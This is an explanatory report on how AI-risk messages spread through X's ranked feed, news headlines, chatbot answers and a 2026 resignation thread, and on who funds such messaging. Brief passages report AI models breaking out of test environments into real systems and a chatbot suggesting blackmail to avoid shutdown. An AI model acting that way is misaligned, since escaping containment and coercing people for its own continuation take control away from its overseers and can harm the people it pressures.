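The example so far assumes that users see every post from the accounts they follow. X's default feed instead ranks posts by how likely the user is to respond, and adds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Researchers can measure the effect by comparing this feed with a chronological one, which shows the latest posts from followed accounts.

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the ranked and chronological feeds of 806 Twitter users in February 2023. Each user rated about 20 posts, half from the top of their ranked feed and half from the chronological one, without being told which was which. The ranked posts expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much posts vary. By convention, 0.2 SD is a small effect and 0.5 SD a medium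 one. The ranked posts also expressed more anxiety (0.23 SD) and sadness (0.22 SD). Among political posts, the difference in anger was 0.75 SD.

Users rated the ranked feed slightly higher overall (0.06 SD), but they wanted its political posts less than those in the chronological feed (−0.18 SD). People evidently respond to posts they would rather not see.

If the pattern is the same for AI, ranking should boost an angry attack on an AI company, or on the people who warn about AI, more than an anxious prediction, and it might not boost a careful probability estimate at all. This is a guess based on political posts, which make up most of the evidence.

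Ranking also changes who people hear from. In an experiment in the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues recorded the first 100 posts that each of several hundred American users would see in X's ranked and chronological feeds (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Posts from news organisations appeared 58% less often in the ranked feed, making up 11.3% of posts compared with 26.7% in the chronological feed. Posts from political activists appeared 27% more often. The average post in the ranked feed had 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. Someone who learns about AI from a ranked feed may therefore see a campaigner's summary of a news story more often than the story itself.

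A newer audit used AI systems in place of people. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days from the 2024 US election. A language model controlled each account, liking posts and following users as one of 14 characters with a set age, background and political outlook. The ranked feed contained more toxic, polarising, political and right-leaning content than the chronological feed. Real people may behave differently from the model, but the results agree with those from human users.

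*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes a test Twitter ran on about 2 million users, some of whom got chronological feeds instead of ranked ones. Ranking favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources over left-leaning ones, but the researchers found no sign that it favoured extreme groups. All of these audits used data from 2024 or earlier, and X can change its ranking system at any time.

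### Do ranked feeds create filter bubbles?

The best-known evidence against filter bubbles comes from Facebook and Instagram. In a study published in 2023, academics working with Meta switched a random set of users to chronological feeds during the 2020 US election. According to Gauthier and colleagues' summary, the switch changed how much political content people saw and made them use the platforms less, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) cites a companion experiment in which people whose feeds contained less content from like-minded sources didn't measurably change their attitudes either.

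Many people feared that YouTube's recommendations led viewers step by step towards extreme videos. Milli and colleagues point to later studies in which viewers often reached extreme channels through links from other sites or their own subscriptions. Inconsistent definitions of "echo chamber" have made it hard for systematic reviews to settle the broader question.

Ranking on X can even show people more posts from the other political side. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, conservative posts made up 5.4% of the political content in Democrats' chronological feeds and 9.3% in their ranked feeds. Epstein and colleagues compared people's stated values, such as caring for others or respecting tradition, with the values expressed in posts. People mostly followed accounts that shared their values (an average correlation of 0.30), but ranking favoured posts that went slightly against them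 (−0.15). Epstein and colleagues suspect that people reply to posts that annoy them and the system then shows them more, but haven't tested this directly.

Letting users choose what they see might strengthen echo chambers. When Milli and colleagues sorted the same posts by what users said they wanted to see, the resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but it was less partisan mainly because it showed fewer posts from the other political side.

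TikTok may be different because it chooses almost everything its users see. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes 323 experiments with fake accounts that first watched either Democratic or Republican videos. In more than 280,000 recommendations over 27 weeks, TikTok showed the two groups systematically different political content.

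The Facebook and Instagram results don't prove that ranking is harmless, because the users had already spent years with ranked feeds. Switching off the ranking didn't undo what they had learned or whom they had chosen to follow. Gauthier and colleagues tested this by also switching ranking on for people who had been using the chronological feed. After seven weeks, those people's views on policy and current events had become 0.12 standard deviations more conservative, and they had followed more conservative activists. Switching ranking off for other users had no comparable effect. The comparison is imperfect because people who choose a chronological feed may differ from those who don't, but the result is a plausible explanation for why the earlier experiments found no effect.

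An experiment on some users also can't show how ranking changes what everyone else writes. If writers have learned that angry posts do well, a chronological feed will be full of angry posts too. The reported results concern people's own attitudes, but a feed could leave those unchanged and still give people a false idea of how many others are worried about AI, as in the majority illusion.

None of this tests for echo chambers in Nguyen's sense, which depend on distrust of outsiders. A feed that favours the other side's angriest posts could make that distrust worse.

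### From feeds to headlines

A post that spreads widely enough can become news, as Jacob Coxon's resignation post did in September 2026. Editors then decide whether to run the story and how to present it, and they can see which headlines people click.

In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) studied how headlines affect clicks, using records from Upworthy, a website famous for its clickbait. Between 2013 and 2015, Upworthy routinely showed random groups of readers different headlines for the same story, so the data are unusually good evidence of cause and effect. The main analysis covered 12,448 of these tests and more than 205 million headline views.

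Each extra negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3%, while each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. The 2.3% increase is relative to an average click rate of only 1.39%, so one negative word would bring about 3 extra clicks for every 10,000 people who saw the headline (142 instead of 139). This effect is small, and other differences between headlines can matter far more. In one of the published examples, the best headline for a story had more than four times the click rate of the worst.

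Words associated with sadness raised the click rate, but words associated with fear lowered it, which the researchers hadn't expected. Words associated with anger made no clear difference. These results count against the simple theory that frightening headlines about AI spread because fear makes people click.

Earlier studies had linked fear and anger to more sharing. Robertson and colleagues suggest the difference may lie in the audience, since people click in private but share in public, where they may want to warn friends or show which side they are on. A frightening AI story might therefore spread widely among people who never read past the headline. Upworthy's readers also chose a site known for uplifting stories, and its tests ended years before ChatGPT, so readers of AI news today may respond differently.

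### Which AI risks make the news?

Extinction gets a small share of AI news coverage. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to find the 16,312 that reported a harm or risk, and to sort those harms and risks into categories. Some of the categories roughly match the five kinds of concern in the first section.

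| Kind of concern | Closest news category | Share of articles that reported a harm or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and economic power | Economic risks | 25.3% |
| False information and fraud | Deception and manipulation, especially in politics | 18.5% |
| Discrimination and surveillance | Privacy; discrimination and bias | 13.6%; 13.0% |
| Deliberate misuse | Content safety, which includes weapons instructions but also child abuse material and harassment | 8.3% |
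| Loss of control and extinction | Existential risks | 7.2% |

An article can appear in more than one row. The smaller figures are approximate, because the language model often categorized harms differently from the researchers. In a check of 1,060 harms, it put 14.6% in a plainly wrong category. The researchers could not read roughly three quarters of the articles they tried to download, because of paywalls and missing pages, so newspapers that charge for access are probably under-represented.

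A second study by the same researchers, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), examined 12,385 articles from six countries and compared American outlets by political leaning. Right-leaning outlets mentioned discrimination and toxic content in 36.1% of their articles about AI harms, compared with 24.9% for left-leaning outlets. The right-leaning outlets were often complaining about bias against conservatives, or about Google's Gemini drawing America's founders as people of colour, while left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour and a pregnant woman whom police arrested after a false facial recognition match. Someone who saw only the percentages might think that right-leaning outlets shared the AI ethics community's concerns.

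Safety coverage also differs by political leaning. In a category that covers both unreliable and dangerous AI systems, left-leaning outlets tended to write about chatbots with weak safeguards, while right-leaning outlets wrote about extinction and loss of control. The 27-country study also found that existential risk appeared in a somewhat larger share of articles from right-leaning outlets (9.1%) than from left-leaning ones (6.8%). Both shares are low, so extinction is not the main story for either group.

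Coverage also varies by region. Existential risk appeared in 9.0% of the articles from Europe and the Middle East, and least often in those from Africa. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) found that North American news about AI stresses caution more than news elsewhere does. But much of the gap disappeared once the researchers accounted for how negative the articles were, and they attribute the rest largely to the general negativity of North American journalism. An American reader could easily mistake that general negativity for particular alarm about AI.

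### How coverage has changed

Concern about controlling AI appeared in newspapers long before ChatGPT. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) cites a study by Fast and Horvitz of 30 years of *New York Times* articles, which found growing concern about losing control of AI and growing hope for its use in health care. Studies of the overall tone of coverage disagree. According to *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), one found no negative slant in the *New York Times* between 1956 and 2018, while another found that coverage in a different set of outlets became steadily more negative during the 2010s.

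After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, coverage of AI rose enormously, and outlets that had barely mentioned AI began to write about it. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* also found that language about danger and risk took up a larger share of the coverage, though its method can't show whether ChatGPT caused this change in tone.

Accounts of what happened next conflict. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a writer who has studied technology coverage for two decades, thinks the mood has shifted from threat towards opportunity, and that people who used to warn of extinction now prefer to talk about national security. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) describes 2025 as a year of "dramatic resurgence" for claims about existential risk, and cites the scenario *AI 2027* and Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Neither account provides article counts. Both could be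 right, since a few prominent warnings can appear while most reporters are writing about something else.

### Panic or promotion?

Weiss-Blatt argues in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* that the media panicked. Her examples include a June 2023 *Time* cover that read "The End of Humanity" and an analysis of British headlines from early 2023, in which only 13% were about positive uses of AI. She also argues that journalists quote warnings of catastrophe without telling readers that many come from the rationality and effective altruism movements, or who pays for that work.

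Some evidence suggests that alarming stories about AI attract readers. A *Guardian* journalist reported that his article on the worst AI scenarios had five times as many readers as his companion piece on the best ones. Ian Hogarth's essay about "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the *Financial Times* website the day it came out. These are only two articles, and they may have done well because they were better written or better promoted.

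Other critics complain of the opposite, that reporters follow the AI companies, turning product launches into news and repeating what executives promise. Both kinds of story might be common because shallow or sensational articles cost less to produce and often attract more readers, according to the journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom Weiss-Blatt quotes.

In the large news studies, coverage of AI doesn't look much like a panic. Only 38% of the AI articles in the 27-country sample reported any harm or risk, and roughly 1,180, less than 3% of the total, mentioned existential risk. But the sample covers almost three years, so it could average out a short burst of alarm in the spring of 2023. It also gives a small item the same weight as a magazine cover. If articles that mentioned existential risk each had five times the readership of an ordinary AI article, they would account for about an eighth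 of all AI news readership.

These figures also don't show that the press is promoting AI companies. An article that mentions no harms could be a rewritten press release, or a report on a medical trial or a court case. Researchers would have to count whom journalists quote to settle this, but Allaham and colleagues sorted articles by risk rather than by who was quoted.

The two complaints can both be true, because company leaders also give warnings. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote in 2024 that ideas from the forum had heavily influenced the leadership of at least four of the five largest AI developers. If he is right, a reporter who relies on executives will hear fears of extinction as well as promises of cures. Critics such as Meredith Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff, cited in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argue that talk of extinction helps the companies by drawing attention away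 from their growing power.

In Freethink, Weiss-Blatt sensibly advises readers to ask who is giving a warning, what ideas lie behind it and who funds it. She applies these questions mainly to people who predict disaster, but they also suit executives who predict abundance and critics who sell books about AI panic, which Weiss-Blatt herself plans to do.

### Chatbots as a new source

People can now ask a chatbot about AI risk instead of reading the news. To test what they might hear, Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers how likely it is that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The question came from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, and each model answered it five times in November 2026. Each model also had to give a range, choose the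 most likely cause from a list of four and briefly explain its answer.

The models' median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% of their estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Among AI researchers who had answered the same question, the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. Someone who consulted several chatbots could easily conclude that informed opinion had settled at about 10%, even though experts disagree widely.

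The agreement among the models adds little evidence about the risk. Developers train their models on much of the same text, which may include the survey results, and 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. If the correlation between the models' errors were 0.5, the formula from the previous section implies that all 241 estimates would be only as informative as about two independent ones. Nobody knows the true correlation, but Kauk also concludes that the estimates are probably not independent judgments. If journalists report the 10% figure and developers train new models on their articles, future chatbots may repeat it with even less variation. Models released since March 2026 already agreed more closely than older ones.

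More expensive models gave higher estimates, rising from 7.0% for a typical model at the cheapest prices to 13.2% at the most expensive. Price is a rough guide to ability, so this could mean that more capable models rate the risk higher. It could equally come from differences in how companies train their expensive models. Kauk's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

The models chose loss of control as the most likely cause in 88% of their answers and deliberate misuse in almost none. But the question had already raised extinction, and the models had to pick from a short list, so their answers are much like prompted agreement in a survey. They don't show that a chatbot would bring up loss of control if somebody simply asked what is worrying about AI. It might well start with scams or jobs. Kauk also used a single English prompt and gave the models no access to the web. Many chatbots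 search the web before they answer, so what they tell people about AI risk may depend on that week's news.

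## Why did one resignation post in September 2026 reach 100 million views?

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and gave his reasons in a seven-post thread on X. The first post passed 100 million views within a day. Better-known people had been leaving AI companies with much the same warning since 2023, but none had drawn a reaction like this.

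### From a thread to the White House

Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called their safety work inadequate, not fake. Coxon said researchers who see the dangers carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He also wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that the remedy might include a temporary ban on making models more capable.

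He told the news site Axios that he had worked at Anthropic for about four months and left two months before his shares would have vested, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026). *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), cites a report that he joined only in July, which would mean he worked there for ten weeks at most. Either way, most of his experience inside AI companies came from OpenAI.

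Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct. His reply came about 83 minutes after Coxon's first post, based on the times encoded in the posts' ID numbers on X. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, and he personally put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

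Coxon described what his colleagues feared would happen by the end of this decade, while Hubinger's estimate covered the next ten years. Retellings soon blurred the difference. The summary attached to paddo's own article gives Hubinger's figure as over 10% "this decade", less than half the time he had allowed. Kasperson and colleagues would expect such changes whenever a message passes through another station.

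Other insiders joined in. Samuel Marks, an Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution". Constantin also reports that a Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop".

According to paddo, the *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his thread appeared on X. The Associated Press followed on 9 September with a report that the public radio outlet MPR News ran on its website as *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

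The heads of the AI companies mostly agreed that there was a danger. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that week that the company was considering slowing its most advanced work, according to unnamed sources in Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026). On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a three-part plan for pacing AI development, which Altman and Elon Musk endorsed. Amodei told CNN the next day that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. But he wrote that pacing didn't mean halting training or technical progress, whereas Coxon had suggested that a temporary halt might be necessary.

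News reports included reactions from three US senators. Chris Murphy, a Democrat, described a "blind race to build a death machine first", and Bernie Sanders, an independent, promised a bill to pause AI development. Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were necessary, according to Axios' *The AI twilight zone*. Cruz's reaction is the most informative of the three because he had been one of the loudest advocates of beating China in AI. Sanders had already proposed banning superintelligence, so his support is weak evidence that the post changed anyone's mind.

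When reporters asked President Trump on 10 September whether he had any concerns about AI causing human extinction, he said, "No, I don't have any," and added that he worried instead about losing to China. *Trump responds to rising AI safety concerns* (Hagstrom, 2026) reports that after Amodei published his plan, Trump predicted AI would do "more good than bad". On 14 September he wrote on Truth Social that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, in a post quoted at length in The Express Tribune's *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe* (2026).

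### Earlier warnings that travelled less

The view count rose quickly and then levelled off. It was above 100 million by the afternoon of 9 September, about 142 million after 36 hours and, according to Forlini (2026), over 150 million on the afternoon of 10 September. By the morning of 13 September, the post had 169 million views, 790,000 likes and 164,000 reposts. At least 59% of those views therefore came in the first day.

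*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the September 2026 post with earlier warnings. Jan Leike, who co-led a safety team at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024 with a post saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". It drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 and warned that "the world is in peril". His post drew roughly 1 million views and 5,000 reposts in 48 hours.

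Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google in May 2023 is harder to compare because he gave his warning in an interview with the *New York Times*, and view counts on X don't include a newspaper's readers. His departure was major news, and people still cited it years later, but his warning lacked the immediate response from politicians of both parties.

These comparisons need some caution. Fortune, which published Lichtenberg's article, says its journalists used generative AI as a research tool and that an editor checked the facts. Other outlets confirm the figures for Coxon, but the only other source here for Leike's and Sharma's is paddo, who links to the same Fortune article and may have copied them. Lichtenberg also links Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of catastrophe to Hinton's 2023 departure, while Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, takes it from a CNN interview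 in August 2026. But even if Leike's post had three times the reported views, Coxon's would still have had about nine times as many as Leike's.

Coxon's post had about 33 times as many reposts as Sharma's but 169 times as many views, or about five times as many views per repost. Accounts with larger followings may have shared his post, X may have recommended it to more strangers, or news stories may have sent readers to it. The figures are too rough to show which, and they cover five days for Coxon's post but only two for Sharma's.

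### Competing explanations

A post that gets 28 times as many views as another doesn't need a cause 28 times as strong. Suppose that a post starts with 610,000 views, and that every 1,000 views lead, through shares and recommendations, to another 900. Those lead to 810 more, and so on, until the total reaches 6.1 million, the same as Leike's. If every 1,000 views lead to 996 more instead, the total is about 150 million. An increase of about 11% in how readily people pass the post on is enough to multiply its reach by 25. (The total is the starting number divided by 1 − *r*, where *r* is the number of further views that each view produces.)

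The starting number and the rates are invented, but the calculation shows why more than one of the explanations below could be true. Several small advantages could have combined to produce the gap.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Data that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that summer gave people new evidence | Similar warnings travelled further after July; people who shared the post mentioned the incidents | Views of similar posts before and after July; comments people added when sharing |
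| Colleagues confirmed the warning | Views sped up after Hubinger and others replied | Views minute by minute; how many viewers also saw the replies |
| Opposition to data centres had primed the audience | Many sharers from outside the AI world had already complained about data centres | Sharers' earlier posts |
| A cascade took off partly by chance | Similar posts with similar backing had very different reach; a few early shares led to most of the views | A full record of who saw the post through whom |
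| Campaigners planned the publicity | Connected accounts shared the post in the first minutes, by arrangement | The same record, plus messages between the people involved |

OpenAI and Anthropic had announced that summer, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained access to real computer systems. This made it easier to imagine AI escaping human control, and Axios describes Washington as already rattled. But the incidents can't fully explain the post's reach. In late July, soon after OpenAI's announcement, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing AI development, and Lichtenberg counts the letter among the episodes that drew a weaker response than the post.

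The letter also complicates paddo's argument that Coxon's post spread because people still working at the companies confirmed it. Insiders had already spoken up together in the letter, which OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's founders signed. Hubinger's reply was much blunter, though, and put a number on the danger. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whom paddo cites, called the replies a "preference cascade", in which people reveal what they already believe once others have done so. In an availability cascade, by contrast, repetition makes the belief itself seem more plausible. Both could have happened here, since insiders may have revealed fears they already had, and repetition may have made those fears seem more plausible to people outside the companies.

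The first Associated Press report suggests that the story could spread without confirmation from colleagues. It said that the posts had already reached more than 100 million people, but it didn't mention Hubinger or any other colleague who agreed. Fortune's version the next day, *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), added that two current employees had backed Coxon. The post's reach could also have prompted colleagues to respond, since employees have more reason to comment on a post that is already widely read. Hubinger replied early, but no published figures show how many views the post had by then.

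Lichtenberg's main explanation is that anger about data centres had made the public more receptive. Surveys found that opposition to data centres became the majority view in about February and March 2026, just as Sharma resigned and long after Leike had. Local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth roughly $130 billion, in the first three months of the year. Over the summer, Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, moved to pause or restrict the industry, which both had previously welcomed.

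The timing fits, but it would also fit anything else that grew between 2024 and September 2026, including AI models' abilities and the number of people using them. People can also oppose a data centre because of electricity prices without fearing extinction. At least one politician connects the two issues: Trump posted about a conspiracy against "AI and Data Centers". It is unknown whether the people who shared Coxon's thread also connected them.

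Chance is the hardest explanation to test because nobody can repeat the events of September 2026. Lichtenberg notes that trivial details, such as when a post goes up or which accounts share it first, can start a cascade.

The earlier cases suggest that no single factor was enough. Leike and Sharma resigned before the summer's incidents, and without senior colleagues publicly agreeing. The July letter came after the incidents and had insiders and an angry public behind it, but nobody resigned and the request was technical. Coxon's post combined a personal sacrifice with plain language about death, and it arrived when all the other conditions were in place. This account is plausible, but with only four cases it's easy to find a combination that sets one apart, and luck would produce the same pattern.

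### Planned publicity and X's ranking system

Some critics think the publicity was planned. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2026) argues that Coxon had believed in AI doom long before he joined the companies, and that he chose his timing with help from a network skilled at handling the press. Goertzel still thinks the fear is sincere. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Wang (2026) alleges a wider campaign that used the resignation. His evidence includes career and funding links between effective altruism and the two non-profits that helped organise the July letter. These links make cooperation easier, but they don't show that anyone arranged Coxon's post.

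The evidence of help with the press is more direct. The *Journal* exclusive was almost certainly agreed in advance, and three accounts that focus on AI policy shared the thread with comments within 15 minutes. The news site Pirate Wires reported that a public relations firm called DEY. was booking Coxon's interviews, although he had said he wasn't working with any outside organisation. One source said the firm had also booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, a prominent AI safety figure, to coincide with Coxon's announcement, according to the site's summary as reposted in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (SmokingJoe, 2026). The sources are anonymous, but if they are right, at least part of the publicity was planned and Coxon's denial was misleading.

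Planning could have given the thread a good start, and early shares matter a lot in a cascade. But as paddo points out, people who resign publicly often arrange coverage beforehand. Most of their messages don't reach 100 million views. Television interviews can't explain much of the total either, since most of the views came in the first day. These critics have published no evidence that fake accounts or paid reposts inflated the count.

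There is also no public evidence of how X's ranking system treated the post. In July 2026, between Sharma's resignation and Coxon's, X changed the system to favour posts from people who follow each other, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *X boosts the posts of users’ mutuals*. That might have helped the thread circulate among AI researchers, many of whom probably follow one another, but it wouldn't obviously have helped it reach strangers.

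X publishes some of its ranking code, and Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* tracks the changes. The penalty for a post that a user is likely to mark "not interested" rose from 43.2 points in August to 47.52 in late September, and kept rising through the autumn. Researchers could use the code to work out what kind of post the system favoured that week. They would need X's own records of how many views came from recommendations and how many from followers to find out how the system treated the resignation post.

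### What 169 million views can show

The view count shows that the post had enormous reach, but not how many people saw it. The Associated Press wrote that the posts had reached more than 100 million "people", but someone who scrolled past the post, opened it later and then saw it again in a friend's repost may have added several views. If the average viewer saw it twice, 169 million views would mean about 85 million people. Those viewers could be anywhere in the world, so dividing the count by the US population would not give the share of Americans who saw it.

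Lichtenberg goes further and treats the views as a kind of vote, writing that more than 100 million accounts are "telling us that the window is open". He means the Overton window, the range of opinions that politicians can safely express. But views don't show agreement, because people see a post before they decide what they think of it, and some looked at this one to mock it. The 790,000 likes, about one for every 214 views, don't measure agreement either, because most users rarely respond to anything, and some people like a post because they admire the writer's courage or want to find it again.

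The view count has no bearing on whether Coxon was right. He made two claims, and the replies support the first more strongly. It was that people building AI fear it could kill everyone. Hubinger's and Marks's replies are good evidence of that, at least for their part of Anthropic, although colleagues who disagreed may have kept quiet. The second claim was that AI really could kill everyone, and Hubinger's 10% estimate is one informed person's judgment. Hinton, whose own estimate is similar, told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". Scribner's other examples range from Yann LeCun, who considers an AI catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, to Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance at 99.99%.

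## Who pays for messages about AI risk, and who gains from them?

The dispute over who arranged Jacob Coxon's publicity is part of a larger argument about money. Wealthy donors pay for research and campaigns about AI catastrophe, while AI investors and executives spend money to elect politicians who favour light regulation. Critics also suspect that AI companies profit from the warnings, because saying a product could end the world makes it sound powerful.

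### From research grants to paid creators

For about a decade, donors who funded warnings of AI catastrophe mostly tried to reach experts. They spent hundreds of millions of dollars on non-profits and grants that urged elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. Many of the people they supported went on to work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the US government. The most influential donors include Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who gives through Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee. Both invested early in Anthropic.

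Nirit Weiss-Blatt, one of the movement's harshest critics, put the total at $1.6 billion in Techdirt's *2024* (2024). About 90% of that is roughly $780 million from Open Philanthropy and $665 million that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) got by selling donated cryptocurrency. FLI is the non-profit that organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The total covers more than publicity, since it includes money that FLI had received but not necessarily spent, and Open Philanthropy's grants for catastrophic risks in general. Weiss-Blatt also lists grants of $7.5 million to the YouTube channel Kurzgesagt and $4.3 million to another channel, Rational Animations. Together they equal about 1.5% of the Open Philanthropy money, and Kurzgesagt makes videos about many subjects besides AI.

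Some of the money goes to journalism, including to Transformer, whose main funder also funds much AI safety research. AI companies have links to newsrooms too. The Philadelphia Inquirer discloses that The Washington Post has a content partnership with OpenAI. Neither arrangement proves that the coverage is slanted, and Transformer has published criticism of the AI safety community's insularity.

More recently, campaigners have started paying people who already have an audience. ControlAI, a non-profit based in Britain, got just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with another YouTube creator got 1.6 million, about 200 times as many, and an episode of the science show SciShow that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million. Paying creators greatly increased ControlAI's reach, but the view counts don't measure how many people wanted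 to hear about AI risk, because many viewers probably came for a creator they already liked.

FLI has funded 30 projects since it launched a programme for digital media in 2025, and its application form lists a planned budget of $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley, California, supports experienced creators for eight weeks on condition that 60% of their content during that time is about AI's impact on society. That can include extinction, but also job losses, the main subject of Janet Oganah, one of the fellows. Some videos that AI safety groups fund don't mention the direst forecasts.

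Creators who earn a living from views also have an incentive to choose alarming material, even without a donor. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested that it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. It then reached 10 million views.

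### Industry money in elections

The best-documented spending by people who want lighter regulation goes through super PACs, American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates. The largest network of AI super PACs, Leading the Future, started in August 2025. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws.

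The main committee had raised $75.5 million by the end of March 2026, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), which draws on Federal Election Commission (FEC) filings. About 99% of the money came from four people: the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who each gave $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, who each gave $12.5 million. The network's own totals are higher because they include affiliated groups, some of which are non-profits that usually don't have to name their donors. The network told NOTUS (2026) that it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 alone, and by April 2026 it was claiming more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

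Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards, also depends on money from the AI industry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated non-profit, on condition that the non-profit didn't spend the money on elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, 42% of it on one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote a state law on AI safety and was running for Congress.

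The side calling for safeguards spent more on that race. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Public First spent about $15 million supporting Bores, while Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him. Together, these figures slightly exceed the $21.3 million that Sledge found. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores later said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). If he is right, the campaign against him also drew attention to AI regulation, which he supported.

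Over the election cycle, AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 seats in Congress. In the closest races, most of the Republicans either network backed lost. Two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to an opponent who had called her "Data Center Darline". Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. But candidates lose for many reasons, and these results don't show how they would have done without the money.

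Much of this spending also didn't pay for messages about AI risk. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that AI super PACs ran advertisements that didn't mention AI at all, including one for a congressional candidate named Gober. Such an advertisement may help elect someone who opposes regulation, but it can't reassure viewers about the technology. The $79 million therefore isn't directly comparable to the sums paid to YouTube creators.

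Ordinary advertising may do more to reassure people. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Michael Serazio (2026) describes his study of more than 70 television commercials for AI, whose themes included efficiency and helping people start businesses. The evidence on paid influencers is weaker. Mind War's *Chatbot Doomerism*, a newsletter hostile to the industry, repeats a report that Microsoft and Google pay influencers $400,000 to $600,000 to promote AI. Even if the figures are right, influencers can praise a chatbot without denying that AI is dangerous.

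### Do companies gain from talk of extinction?

AI companies could benefit from talk of extinction whether or not the risk is real. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists several ways this could happen. Such talk makes the companies' products seem powerful, attracts investors and helps recruit people who want important work. It also gives executives influence over regulation and draws attention away from disputes about copyright and surveillance. Media companies can gain too, because dramatic stories bring in readers.

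OpenAI and Anthropic both hope to sell shares to the public at enormous valuations, and Serazio argues that warnings about AI help sell it, because a technology capable of wiping out civilisation should also be able to handle office work. He doesn't accuse Coxon of lying, since a warning can be sincere and still work as an advertisement. The columnist Parmy Olson (2026) makes a similar argument about jobs in *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*. She wrote in April 2026 that talk of extinction had gone out of fashion and that executives were now selling AI by warning that it would replace workers. Five months later extinction was back in the headlines. The marketing explanation is hard to test because it can be applied to every kind of warning.

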